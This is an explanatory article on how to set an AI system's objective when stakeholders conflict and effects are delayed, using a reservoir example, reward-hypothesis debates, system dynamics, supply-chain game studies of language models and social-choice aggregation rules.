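# Defining an AI system's objective when stakeholders conflict and effects are delayed

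## What it means to give an AI system an objective for many people over time

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a rule that scores outcomes, and engineers build or train a system to score highly on it. A chess program's objective comes from the rules of the game, under which a win scores more than a draw. No such rulebook exists for a system that allocates water, loans, donor organs or places in a news feed. The people it serves want different things from it, and its decisions change the conditions for its later ones. For example, a family denied a loan this year may have a weaker application next year. Whoever writes the objective has to decide whose interests count toward the score and how much weight to give a benefit that arrives in ten years.

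Most of the vocabulary for setting such an objective comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called reward.

### A reservoir for farmers, a town and a fishery

Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir. Once a year, before the dry season, it decides how much water to send to farmers through a canal, to a town's pipes, and to the river below the dam, where a fishery depends on the flow. Water released this year won't be available next year. The effect on the fishery takes longer to appear. Low flow in the spawning season kills young fish that nobody would have caught for another four years, so the catch doesn't drop until then.

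The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In this example, it is the volume of stored water and the number of fish of each age. An *action* is one year's set of releases. A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and could include "when the reservoir is under half full, cut the farmers' water by a third." The *reward* is the number the program receives after each action as a measure of how that year went. A *stakeholder* is anyone whose interests the decisions affect, whether or not they use or own the system. This includes the farmers, the townspeople, the fishing crews, and whoever will want to fish the river in thirty years.

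Real reservoirs pose the same conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes a lake whose operator stores water through winter and spring for the irrigation season, which raises the risk of floods for people on the shore. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material* (2014) gives a simpler version, in which the state is the stored volume, the action is the release, and the inflow is random. One penalty applies to every unit by which the lake exceeds a flood threshold, and another to every unit by which the release falls short of demand.

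*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger model of the Nile. A program sets the releases from four dams every month for 20 years, making 240 decisions. Its state consists of the storage behind each dam and the month of the year. It receives four separate rewards, which track irrigation shortfalls in Egypt, irrigation shortfalls in Sudan, the water level that Egypt's High Aswan Dam needs to generate power, and the electricity from the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam upstream.

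### The standard form and what it takes for granted

With a single reward, the usual objective fits on one line:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the score of the policy $\pi$, and the program's task is to find the policy with the highest score. In year $t$, counted from now, the state is $s_t$, the action is $a_t$, and the reward for taking that action in that state is $r(s_t, a_t)$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that multiplies a reward once for each year until it arrives. The sum adds up the discounted rewards. Because chance events such as rainfall affect that total, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ averages it over the possible futures when the program follows $\pi$, weighting each by its probability.

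The choice of a technical setting, the discount factor, can decide a dispute between people without anyone expressing a view on it. Suppose an extra unit of water is worth 1.0 to the farmers this summer, or 1.4 to the fishery four years from now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the fishery's gain counts for $1.4 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.92$, so the farmers get the water. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it counts for about 1.14, so the fishery gets the water.

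Two of the formula's assumptions do not hold in the valley. One is that a single party's reward is enough. The function $r$ returns one number a year. If a lone farmer ran the program on his own pond, that number could be his harvest. In the valley, somebody has to combine the harvest, the water supply and the catch into one number before the formula applies, and the formula does not specify how.

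The other assumption is that people and their preferences stay the same. The program scores year 30 with the same $r$ as year 0. Ten years of reliable irrigation will lead some farmers to replace wheat with orchards. A drought that ruins one season's wheat can kill an orchard, so the policy itself has increased the farmers' need for reliable water. If the fishery fails, the crews sell their boats and leave, and an objective that averages satisfaction over current residents may rise because the people who lost most no longer live there. None of the five numbers in the Nile model's state tracks such changes, although Osika and colleagues list population growth among the pressures on the river. Adding orchards and boats to the state improves the forecast, but the modeller still has to decide whether to judge the result by the wishes people had before the program ran or by the ones they have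 afterwards.

### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone affected

Much writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, considers one person who gives an instruction and does or doesn't get what they wanted. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call this *direct alignment*, where the system's goals match its operator's, whatever happens to others. *Social alignment* means that the system's goals match the broader goals of society, including the welfare of everyone the system affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated. For example, if the water authority is funded by farmers' fees and sets its program to maximise fee income, the program can do this flawlessly while the river runs dry.

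In two of their examples, a character called Mark builds a recommender system to maximise engagement on a social network, then learns that it polarises its users. In the first, Mark is dismayed. Direct alignment failed because the goal he chose was too narrow to get him what he wanted. In the second, he carries on regardless. The software and the harm are the same, but this is a failure of social alignment, and making the system follow Mark more faithfully will not help anyone.

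Korinek and Balwit also split the work into identifying a goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to carry it out. This separates a bad objective from a good one that a system pursues badly. In their example of bad execution, Ted wants a résumé screener without racial bias and leaves race out of the training data, but the system infers it from names and addresses. The reservoir program would have a similar problem if everyone accepted its objective but its rainfall forecast was based on unusually wet decades. Its managers would need a better forecast. The valley's harder problem is identifying the goal, because three parties in conflict have no single intention for an engineer to discover.

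*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts research by whether one or many stakeholders delegate to one or many AI systems. The reservoir falls under its category of multi/single delegation, in which many stakeholders delegate to one system.

### Can one number carry several aims?

An obvious way to fit the valley into the standard form is to weight each party's reward and add them up. Whether this loses anything has long been disputed. The dispute starts from the *reward hypothesis*, the conjecture that everything we mean by goals comes down to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) made the related but bolder proposal that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They wrote that a single reward can represent weighted combinations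 of objectives, and they treated learning with several objectives as a special case that a solution to the general problem would also cover.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They also pointed out that a weighted sum cannot reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose the valley has three policies available. One gives the farmers 10 and the fishery 0, another does the reverse, and a compromise gives each side 4. The compromise is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no available policy makes one side better off without making the other worse off. Yet no weights select it. With equal weights it scores 4 and each extreme scores 5, and unequal weights raise the score of one extreme above 5. A defender of the sum can answer that tossing a coin between the extremes gives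 each side 5 on average, but after the toss one side still ends up with nothing.

Strict priorities are harder to express with weights. The town may insist that drinking water comes first and that other uses only break ties. An engineer can often get close to this with a very large weight on drinking water, but under any finite weight, a large enough harvest could outweigh a small shortage. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that several such rules generally have no equivalent single *Markovian* reward, meaning one that depends only on the present state and action. For example, the rule "do as well as possible for the worst-off party" has an equivalent only if the same party comes out worst under every policy, in which case that party's reward is the whole objective.

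Priorities also change. A program trained only on the total reward has no record of how much came from the fishery, so it has to learn again when people in the valley decide that fish matter more. With separate rewards, it can learn good policies for many weightings in advance and switch between them. Vamplew and colleagues use this ability in a routine called "review and adjust": compute policies for the whole range of trade-offs, select one, run it, inspect the results, and revise the selection or the list of objectives. After a bad outcome, the overseers can check which aim the program sacrificed and which aim it favored instead.

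Those who favour a single number can answer part of this by noting that a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so if people want a weighted sum, separate signals add nothing in theory. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) accepts this but still favours separate rewards because they make the objective easier to specify.

A fuller answer came from Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, who replaced the conjecture with a theorem. A single Markovian reward can express a set of preferences over uncertain futures exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

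- **Completeness:** they rank any two prospects, if only as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** they contain no cycles.
- **Independence:** a preference between two prospects survives when a lottery mixes each of them with the same third one.
- **Continuity:** for any middling prospect, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** placing the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a discount factor and changes nothing else about the comparison.

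Having several aims does not alone violate any of these conditions. The driverless taxi in their own example, which must balance safety, punctuality and energy use, needs only one reward if its designer's trade-offs meet the conditions. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept this for biological agents too, and add that the state can include weights that vary with circumstances. But they argue that an aim in the form of a limit cannot be reduced to a single reward.

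Suppose the rule for the reservoir is "maximise the harvest, provided the river's expected flow stays at or above its minimum". Plan A yields a harvest of 3 and exactly meets the minimum, while Plan B yields 10 and misses it by 2, so the rule selects A. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the chosen plan and Plan C, which grows nothing and leaves the river 4 above the minimum. Averaged over the toss, both gambles meet the minimum, and the harvest is 5 with B and 1.5 with A, so the rule selects B. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the choice, which violates independence, so no single reward reproduces the rule.

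Someone who finds independence compelling will blame the rule, and they are right that a minimum that holds only on average doesn't protect fish in a dry year. The valley could instead forbid every release that leaves the river too low and maximise one number over the remaining actions. This works, but the objective then includes a prohibition that is not part of the reward.

Violations of completeness are harder to fix. A crew that refuses to say how many tonnes of grain would make up for the end of fishing is not indifferent between the two, and no reward value can represent its refusal to compare them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding such goals.

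In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a more flexible way to express the objective as a single number. A neural network would combine many measured signals into one reward according to the user's goal. If the user wanted to get fitter, for example, the reward would be some function of heart rate, sleep and steps, and the user's reported satisfaction would correct that function over time. This would help somewhat with changing priorities. It does little for conflict between parties, because the scheme as they sketch it has only one user, and in the valley that user would presumably be the water authority.

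The two camps are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues asked what could produce intelligence, and thought that almost any reward might produce it in a rich enough world, even one point for each round pebble an agent collects. Even if they are right, that would not give the valley an objective.

Keeping the rewards separate has its own drawbacks. In the Nile study, the best of three general-purpose learning algorithms covered 68% of the range of trade-offs that a specialised water-management method found. It returned 41 policies on average, compared with 327 for the specialised method, and someone still has to choose among them. Each reward also groups many people together, since all of Egypt's irrigators share one number. *MARLIN* (2025), a reservoir controller with separate goals for safety, supply, ecology and efficiency, still weighs one group against another, because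 its flood-safety term includes a weight that sets the priority of populated areas.

### The same problem in frontier models

Developers of large language models face a version of this choice because they want answers that are helpful, honest and safe at once. Most methods still combine the several rewards into one, according to the survey of earlier work in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). In an experiment in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), training on an equal-weight sum of the rewards raised a model's helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.68 but lowered honesty from 0.30 to 0.29 and truthfulness from 0.19 to 0.15. A method that kept the preference data for each value separate improved all three scores, though it raised helpfulness less. The two methods also used different training algorithms,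 so the comparison can't show that the sum alone caused the declines.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026) argue in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* that many failures of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are failures to select the right objective, as distinct from a lack of capability or poor measurement of the right objective. Code that must pass tests has a clear target, unlike medical advice or the work of an agent with access to someone's email. In their formulation, the system must first work out from the context which objectives apply, which of them are constraints that no gain elsewhere can override, and whose interests count. It then chooses an action, which may be to ask a question, refuse, or pass the case to a human.

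They treat the adequacy of a single score as something to test. The score is adequate if it ranks actions nearly as the responsible people would and rarely leads to a broken constraint, even under stress. They also prove a small negative result about weighted sums. Suppose two actions get the same scores on every objective in two situations, but a constraint applies in only one situation and reverses the right choice there. A weighted sum must rank the actions the same way in both situations, so it is wrong in one of them. In the valley, for example, the same releases might produce the same harvest and catch in an ordinary year and in a year when a court has ordered extra flow for the river.

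Adding the court order to the inputs fixes this, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so the result doesn't refute the single-number side. The difficulty is then knowing which inputs to include, and delayed effects make that harder. They mention a tutoring system that seems helpful while it weakens a student's long-term learning, and requests that involve a third person's data or a future user. A satisfied rating from the person in the conversation carries little information about any of these. Similarly, this year's harvest and water bills are poor evidence of fish losses four years from now.

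## Modelling delays and feedback with stocks and flows

Forecasting the valley's catch four years ahead requires a model of how this year's releases affect it. *System dynamics* is a method for building such models. It describes a social or technical system by its stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops, and simulates them. Jay Forrester developed it at MIT in the mid-1950s. Managers at General Electric had told him that employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle, which the business cycle could not explain. Forrester worked through the plants' hiring and layoff rules by hand and found that they were causing the cycle. An AI system's own past decisions can likewise cause the problem it is now correcting.

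### Stocks, flows and loops

A *stock* is a quantity that accumulates, such as the water in the reservoir. A *flow* is the rate at which something fills or drains it. One equation connects them:

$$S(t+\Delta t) = S(t) + \Delta t\,\left[I(t) - O(t)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the stock, $I$ the inflow, $O$ the outflow and $\Delta t$ the length of a time step. If a reservoir holds 500 units, takes in 30 a month and releases 50, it will hold 480 after one month. The stock keeps falling as long as the outflow exceeds the inflow, even while the inflow is rising.

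A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes through which a decision alters the conditions of later decisions. A *reinforcing* loop amplifies a change. For example, more adult fish lay more eggs, so there are more adults four years later. A *balancing* loop counteracts a change. For example, reliable irrigation encourages more demand for water from the valley's orchards, and this demand lowers the reservoir and makes irrigation less reliable.

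Modellers sketch these chains in a *causal loop diagram*. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, with a plus sign if the two move in the same direction and a minus sign if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an odd number of minus signs is balancing, and any other loop is reinforcing. The orchard loop has one minus sign, on the arrow from water demand to reservoir level. A double slash across an arrow marks a long delay.

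You usually can't predict how a system will behave from a diagram alone, because it doesn't show how strong each loop is or when one becomes stronger than another. To predict the behaviour, the modeller writes an equation for each flow, estimates the numbers in it, and runs a simulation. At each step, the computer calculates the flows from the current stocks, then updates the stocks. The steps have to be short because the calculation holds the flows constant within each one. For example, if a pond holds 100 units of water and drains at a rate of half its current volume per month, simulating the month in one step leaves 50 units. Using four equal steps leaves 58.6, closer to the exact answer of 60.7, because the outflow is reduced at each step as the pond empties. Modellers usually shorten the step until the result stops changing.

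### How a delay turns a correction into a cycle

Suppose the town has a storage pond that should hold 100 units and now holds 80. Each week the operator orders enough to close the gap, or orders a removal if the pond is too full. Deliveries and removals both take two weeks. The table compares the results when he ignores the orders already on their way and when he subtracts them from the gap.

| Week | Stock if he ignores them | His order | Stock if he counts them | His order |
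|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | +20 | 80 | +20 |
| 1 | 80 | +20 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 120 | −20 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | −20 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | +20 | 100 | 0 |

In week 1, the pond still holds 80 because the first delivery hasn't arrived, so he orders the same 20 units again. Once both deliveries are in, he has 120, and he makes the same mistake in the other direction. The cycle repeats every six weeks forever, without any outside disturbance.

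Let $x_t$ be the stock minus the target. Then $x_t = x_{t-1} - x_{t-2}$, since this week's delivery equals the gap of two weeks ago. Trying a solution of the form $\lambda^t$ gives $\lambda^2 - \lambda + 1 = 0$. Its roots are complex numbers of size exactly 1, so the swings stay the same size. Smaller orders reduce the swings. If he orders only half the gap each week, the stock overshoots to 105 and then settles, and if he orders a quarter, it rises slowly to 100 without overshooting. A longer delay makes the swings worse. If the delay is three weeks instead of two and he orders the full gap, the stock climbs to 140, then drops to 20, and the swings keep growing.

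In reinforcement learning terms, the orders on their way are part of the state. The pond's level is 80 in both week 0 and week 1, but the right order is 20 in week 0 and nothing in week 1. A program given only the level cannot distinguish the two weeks, and changing the reward would not fix this.

### How people handle delayed systems

Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, proposed a general rule for how managers order:

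$$\text{order} = \text{expected losses} + \alpha_S\,(S^* - S) + \alpha_{SL}\,(SL^* - SL)$$

The starred symbols are targets, $SL$ is the *supply line* of goods ordered but not yet received, and each $\alpha$ is the fraction of a gap that the manager tries to close in one period. An order can't fall below zero. If $\alpha_{SL}$ is zero, the manager ignores goods already on order, which is the pond operator's mistake. Sterman illustrates this with a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until extra meals cover the table.

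Sterman tested the rule on people playing the Beer Distribution Game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player orders from the next firm up the chain, and the goods arrive after a delay. Holding stock costs money, and unfilled orders cost more. The players share the aim of keeping the chain's total cost low, but only the retailer sees what customers want. In the standard version, customers buy four units a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. That single increase set off large swings in orders. Sterman's rule explained the players' behaviour well, and the estimates showed that they failed to account for orders already placed. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

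Surprise at the jump in demand can't be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the distribution of customer demand and removed the usual operational causes, yet orders still varied more further up the supply chain. Fu and Gonzalez found that performance in the game improved significantly with repetition, which counts against the view that people lack the mental capacity for such tasks. But the overseers of a fishery with a four-year delay get far fewer rounds of practice than a warehouse manager does.

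People also misjudge stocks when there is no delay or feedback. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All had taken calculus. Nearly everyone could say when the most people entered (96%) and left (95%). Only 44% could say when the store was fullest, which is when the two lines cross, and 31% when it was emptiest. The most common mistake was to pick the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most, as if a stock had to peak when its net inflow does. By the same reasoning, many adults believe that the amount of greenhouse gas in the air will stabilise while emissions still exceed removals.

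Researchers disagree about how deep this failure goes. Cronin and his co-authors varied the displays, the setting and the incentives, and concluded that people do not grasp accumulation. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* reports that most participants reached the right answer when the problem was presented in words. Perhaps people look for a peak when they see a graph but not when they read a sentence. Either way, if a water authority consults the valley's residents using charts of inflow and outflow, they may answer a different question from the one it asked.

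### Language models in the same game

Language models have also been tested on the beer game, and the best of them managed the supply line better than Sterman's human players did. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), four models each ran a whole supply chain for 40 simulated days, with a separate copy of the model at every firm. The study estimated how much weight each agent gave to goods on order relative to goods in stock. Sterman's players averaged 34%, compared with 69% to 90% for agents running on GPT-6.1 Terra, 52% to 84% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 47% to 80% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never exceeded 27%, and in two of the four roles it ordered more when more goods were already on order.

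In normal weather, the four chains cost between 4% and 77% more than a simple formula that orders enough to bring each firm's stock, including goods on order, up to a fixed level. All four cost less than a chain following Sterman's estimates of how people order, which cost more than twice as much as the formula. The comparison with people is rough, since those estimates come from a different version of the game.

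The results were worse when Joo and colleagues added a warning that a typhoon might close the import port for three days. The formula saved a little money if only the importer stocked up, by half the expected shortage. Every language model's chain cost more on average with the warning than without it, though for the two OpenAI models the difference could be due to chance. Sonnet's importer kept ordering about two extra units a day while the port was shut, though nothing could arrive until it reopened. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so they may be capable of better.

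An average can also hide how erratic an agent is. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared smaller and older models with student teams from 12 university classes. GPT-5 mini's costs in the game were 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. But over 30 runs of the same 25-week game, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst run. Choosing each order by majority vote over 100 sampled answers did not make the results steadier, which suggests that the ordering policy was at fault rather than random noise.

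Long and colleagues steadied Qwen by training it with reinforcement learning on simulated games. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. The best of the four rewards they tried counted against each order all the costs that the same firm ran up from that week to the end of the game, so the penalty for a bad order in week 3 included the cost of the surplus that arrived in week 7.

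### Scoring a simulated path

Once a model can simulate the valley, an objective can score the whole path that a policy produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(x_t, a_t) + \gamma^{T}\, V(x_T)\right]$$

This is the standard form with two changes. The sum stops at a *time horizon* $T$, and an *end condition* $V$ puts a value on the stocks $x_T$ that remain then. In the beer game, each week's reward is minus that week's costs, $\gamma$ is 1, and $V$ is zero, so leftover beer is worth nothing.

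Suppose the valley has two possible policies, and future earnings are not discounted. The first sends nearly all the water to the farms, which earn 10 a year. The fishery earns 6 a year for the first four years, since those fish have already hatched, and nothing after that. The second policy leaves more water in the river, so the farms earn 7 and the fishery 6 every year. Over four years the first policy earns more, by 64 to 52. Over eight years both earn 104, and over twelve the second earns more, by 156 to 144. The ranking depends on how many years the modeller counts, even though the stakeholders' preferences stay the same.

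The end condition can also reverse the answer. Over six years the first policy leads by 84 to 78, but the second wins if the objective assigns a value above 6 to a living fishery at the end. With $V$ at zero, the objective also rewards emptying the reservoir in the final year. Joo and colleagues guarded against this kind of problem by telling their agents that the business would run for about 60 days, then stopping at day 40. The valley could instead require the final water level to be no lower than the initial one, which is a decision about what the next generation is owed.

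The *model boundary*, the line between what a model explains and what it leaves out or takes as given, matters more than either. Take the fish out of the model and the first policy wins by 10 to 7 in every year, at any horizon. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, treat people left outside an optimisation as bearers of externalities. In their example a company assigns time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue, and loses the conversations that used to happen there. Their remedy is to add the harms and benefits to outsiders to the objective, each with a weight:

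$$f(x) = f_{\text{insiders}}(x) + \gamma\, E^{-}(x) - \delta\, E^{+}(x)$$

The program minimises $f$. The first term is the cost to the people whose goals the optimisation already includes, while $E^{-}$ measures harm to outsiders and $E^{+}$ measures benefit to them. Here $\gamma$ is a penalty weight, not a discount factor.

Adding terms is a sensible start, but it helps only the outsiders somebody has thought of. It can also miss harm that builds up. Nokhiz and colleagues warn that feedback can turn a small loss of morale into lasting dysfunction. Similarly, in the valley, fewer spawning fish this year mean even fewer in the next generation. A penalty on this year's low flow won't capture that decline, so the model has to include the fish as a stock.

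### A tax policy that learned in a simulated economy

*The AI Economist*, published in 2020 by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce, is a well-known attempt to optimise a social objective inside a simulation. Four simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money. A planner program set income tax rates for each of ten tax years, and the workers shared the revenue equally. The workers and the planner learned at the same time by reinforcement learning. The workers were rewarded for earning income with little effort, and the planner was rewarded for increasing equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity was the workers' total money, and equality ranged from 0, when one worker had all the money, to 1, when they all had the same amount.

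The planner's reward at each step was the change in the product of equality and total wealth. Without discounting, these changes add up to the product at the end of the run, so the objective depended mostly on the economy's final state. Multiplying the two is also a value judgement, because it treats doubling equality as worth halving total wealth.

The learned policy scored 16% higher than a tax formula based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez. It also remained effective when workers learned to reduce their tax by alternating years of high and low income. The best argument for the approach is that a planner trained against workers with fixed habits would never have encountered this tactic.

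The simulation's limits come mostly from what it leaves out. Each worker's skill stayed fixed for the whole run, so the simulation could not capture the harm from a tax that discouraged training. It also had no firms or banks. When Zheng and colleagues tested the learned policy on paid human participants, it balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula, so the 16% lead did not carry over to people.

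Later simulators included more of the economy. *TaxAI* (2023) simulates up to 10,000 households that save as well as work. *LLM Economist* (2025) replaces the workers with up to 100 language-model characters drawn from US census statistics, and its planner, also a language model, proposes the tax brackets. This planner again beat the Saez formula on social welfare, but the welfare measured was that of the characters, so how far the result applies to real taxpayers depends on how closely the characters resemble them.

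### How well AI builds these models

All of this requires a model, and AI tools now do part of the work of building one. BEAMS, a project based at the University at Buffalo, tests how well they do this. *BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) reports results for seven language models on three kinds of task.

| Task | Number of tests | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing causal loop diagrams | 53 | 72% | 89% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
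| Building stock-and-flow models | 46 | 52% | 63% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Discussing an existing model | 17 | 65% | 94% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The high scores for diagrams come largely from translation tests, in which the tool reads simple sentences about made-up nouns and draws the links they describe, so it can't rely on what it already knows. Three other tests give it a short text about a real situation, such as a pandemic, and check for the causes that experts consider essential. No model passed more than one of these three. The tools were also weak at correcting faulty equations. The best model succeeded in three of seven cases, while tools that only had to describe the errors succeeded in five to seven of seven. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest giving the description to the tool that makes the repair.

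In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) ran the same 53 diagram tests on a wider set of models. Cloud-hosted models scored 75% to 89%, and the best model Leitch ran on his own computer, Kimi K2.5, scored 77%. The gap was widest when a model had to add to an existing diagram. GPT-5.1 passed all eight of those tests, while Kimi passed one. The local models typically dropped existing links and invented new ones to close a loop. In the valley, a tool that dropped the link from river flow to young fish would have changed the model's boundary without anyone deciding to.

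Leitch ran each test with a single random seed, and three tests of causal reasoning are too few to separate good models from lucky ones. Both benchmarks also used older models than the typhoon study did, so current tools probably do better. A gap that is harder to close is that BEAMS doesn't yet test its own principle that tools should inform without bias. Its members are considering a test of whether a tool can express rival accounts of the same system, which matters when stakeholders disagree about how the system works.

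Fitting a model to data catches some errors. In *G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the simulator's structure as code, and a search procedure then adjusts the numbers to fit the simulated paths to the records. The language model revises the structure using a summary of the remaining mismatches, such as overestimated intensive-care occupancy at weekends. The method can also estimate how uncertain the numbers are, but Holt and colleagues point out that this estimate takes the structure as correct. If the language model leaves out the fishery and the records cover only harvests and water levels, the simulator can fit them closely, and its error bars will not widen to reflect the omission.

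## Choosing whose interests count and combining them

A simulation can forecast how each release policy will affect harvests, tap water and fish, but somebody still has to rank the outcomes. Suppose three policies remain for the valley, and each party has scored how much it would benefit from each.

| Policy | Farmers | Town | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 6 | 3 |

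The totals are 19 for A, 15 for B and 18 for C, so a program that adds up the scores will choose A. That choice depends on whose scores the table includes and what those scores measure.

### Who counts, and what counts

If the farmers own the program and count only themselves, A wins. A still wins if they add the town, which also uses the program. The fishery neither owns nor uses it, and adding its column cuts A's lead over C to one point. A fourth column could represent the people who will fish the river in thirty years, many of them not yet born. If they get the same scores as today's crews, the totals become 20, 19 and 21, and C wins.

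In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026), like Korinek and Balwit, considers more than a system's operator. LaCroix argues that anyone who calls a system aligned must also say for whom, to what degree, and what is given up to achieve it. In predictive policing, one of LaCroix's examples, the communities most affected by the predictions have the least power to correct the model.

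Someone also has to state the preferences of each party whose interests count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) points out that small children and animals need others to speak for them. The same goes for the unborn. For everyone else, the paper suggests democratic methods, such as electing delegates or choosing a representative sample as a citizens' assembly does. AI developers have often recruited raters through crowd-work platforms such as Mechanical Turk, which reach only the people who sign up.

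The choice of policy also depends on what the scores measure. Suppose the town's scores record its residents' preferences, and most of the extra water in A would go on lawns. If the scores measured welfare, narrowly defined as health, the town might get 5 from every policy, because all three supply enough water for drinking and washing. The totals would then be 16, 15 and 17, so C would have the highest total. But a higher total can't override a right, so if the crews have a right to a catch worth at least 4, only B is permissible.

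*Welfarism* is the view that only people's preferences or welfare matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates a difficulty for it with Peter, who is rich, and Paul, who is poor. Paul favours a transfer from Peter to himself, and Peter opposes it. If Peter were poor and Paul rich, their preferences would be the same, but the transfer would take from the poor to give to the rich. A rule that uses only their rankings has to treat the two transfers alike. A welfarist can distinguish them by measuring how much each man gains or loses, but this requires comparing one man's gain with the other's loss.

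### Four rules and three answers

An *aggregation rule* turns several stakeholders' interests into one ranking or score. Suppose stakeholder $i$ gets benefit $u_i$ from a policy. The *weighted sum* is $\sum_i w_i u_i$, where the weight $w_i$ sets how much stakeholder $i$ counts. *Nash welfare* is the product of the benefits, $\prod_i u_i$. *Maximin* ranks policies by the benefit to the worst-off stakeholder, $\min_i u_i$. *Majority vote* compares policies two at a time and ranks the one that more stakeholders prefer above the other.

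| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, equal weights | 19 | 15 | 18 | A |
| Product | 80 | 120 | 162 | C |
| Maximin | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |
| Majority vote | beats B and C | loses to both | beats B | A |

In moving from A to C, the farmers lose 1, the town loses 2, and the fishery gains 2, so the sum falls. The product doubles because it depends on proportional changes. The farmers lose a tenth of their benefit and the town loses a quarter, while the fishery's benefit triples. Under maximin, the losses to the farmers and the town matter only if one of those groups becomes the worst-off party. The vote doesn't measure the size of any gain or loss.

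The rules also depend on units in different ways. Suppose the fishery switches to a finer scale that triples all its scores. The sums become 21, 23 and 24, so the sum's choice moves from A to C, as it would if the fishery had a weight of 3. Maximin moves from B to C. The product triples for every policy and still selects C, and the vote still selects A. But the product depends on where each scale starts. If the fishery used a lower baseline that added 5 to each of its original scores, the products would be 480, 270 and 432, and A would win. The sum would still select A, since every total would rise by 5.

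Averaging people's ratings gives them a reason to misreport. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks an AI system's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest rating would make the average 5, but a rating of 0 would bring it down to 4, closer to the 3 the rater wants. Using the median removes the incentive in this case, because the median is 6 either way.

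### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the weighted sum, in a theorem from 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance, as the results of a release policy depend on rain. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three premises for a fixed population:

1. For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. These are the first four conditions in the theorem on the reward hypothesis: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity.
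2. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that overall value is a weighted sum of individual values:

$$V(p) = c + \sum_i w_i V_i(p)$$

Here $V_i(p)$ is the expected utility of lottery $p$ for person $i$, each weight $w_i$ is positive, and the constant $c$ doesn't affect the ranking.

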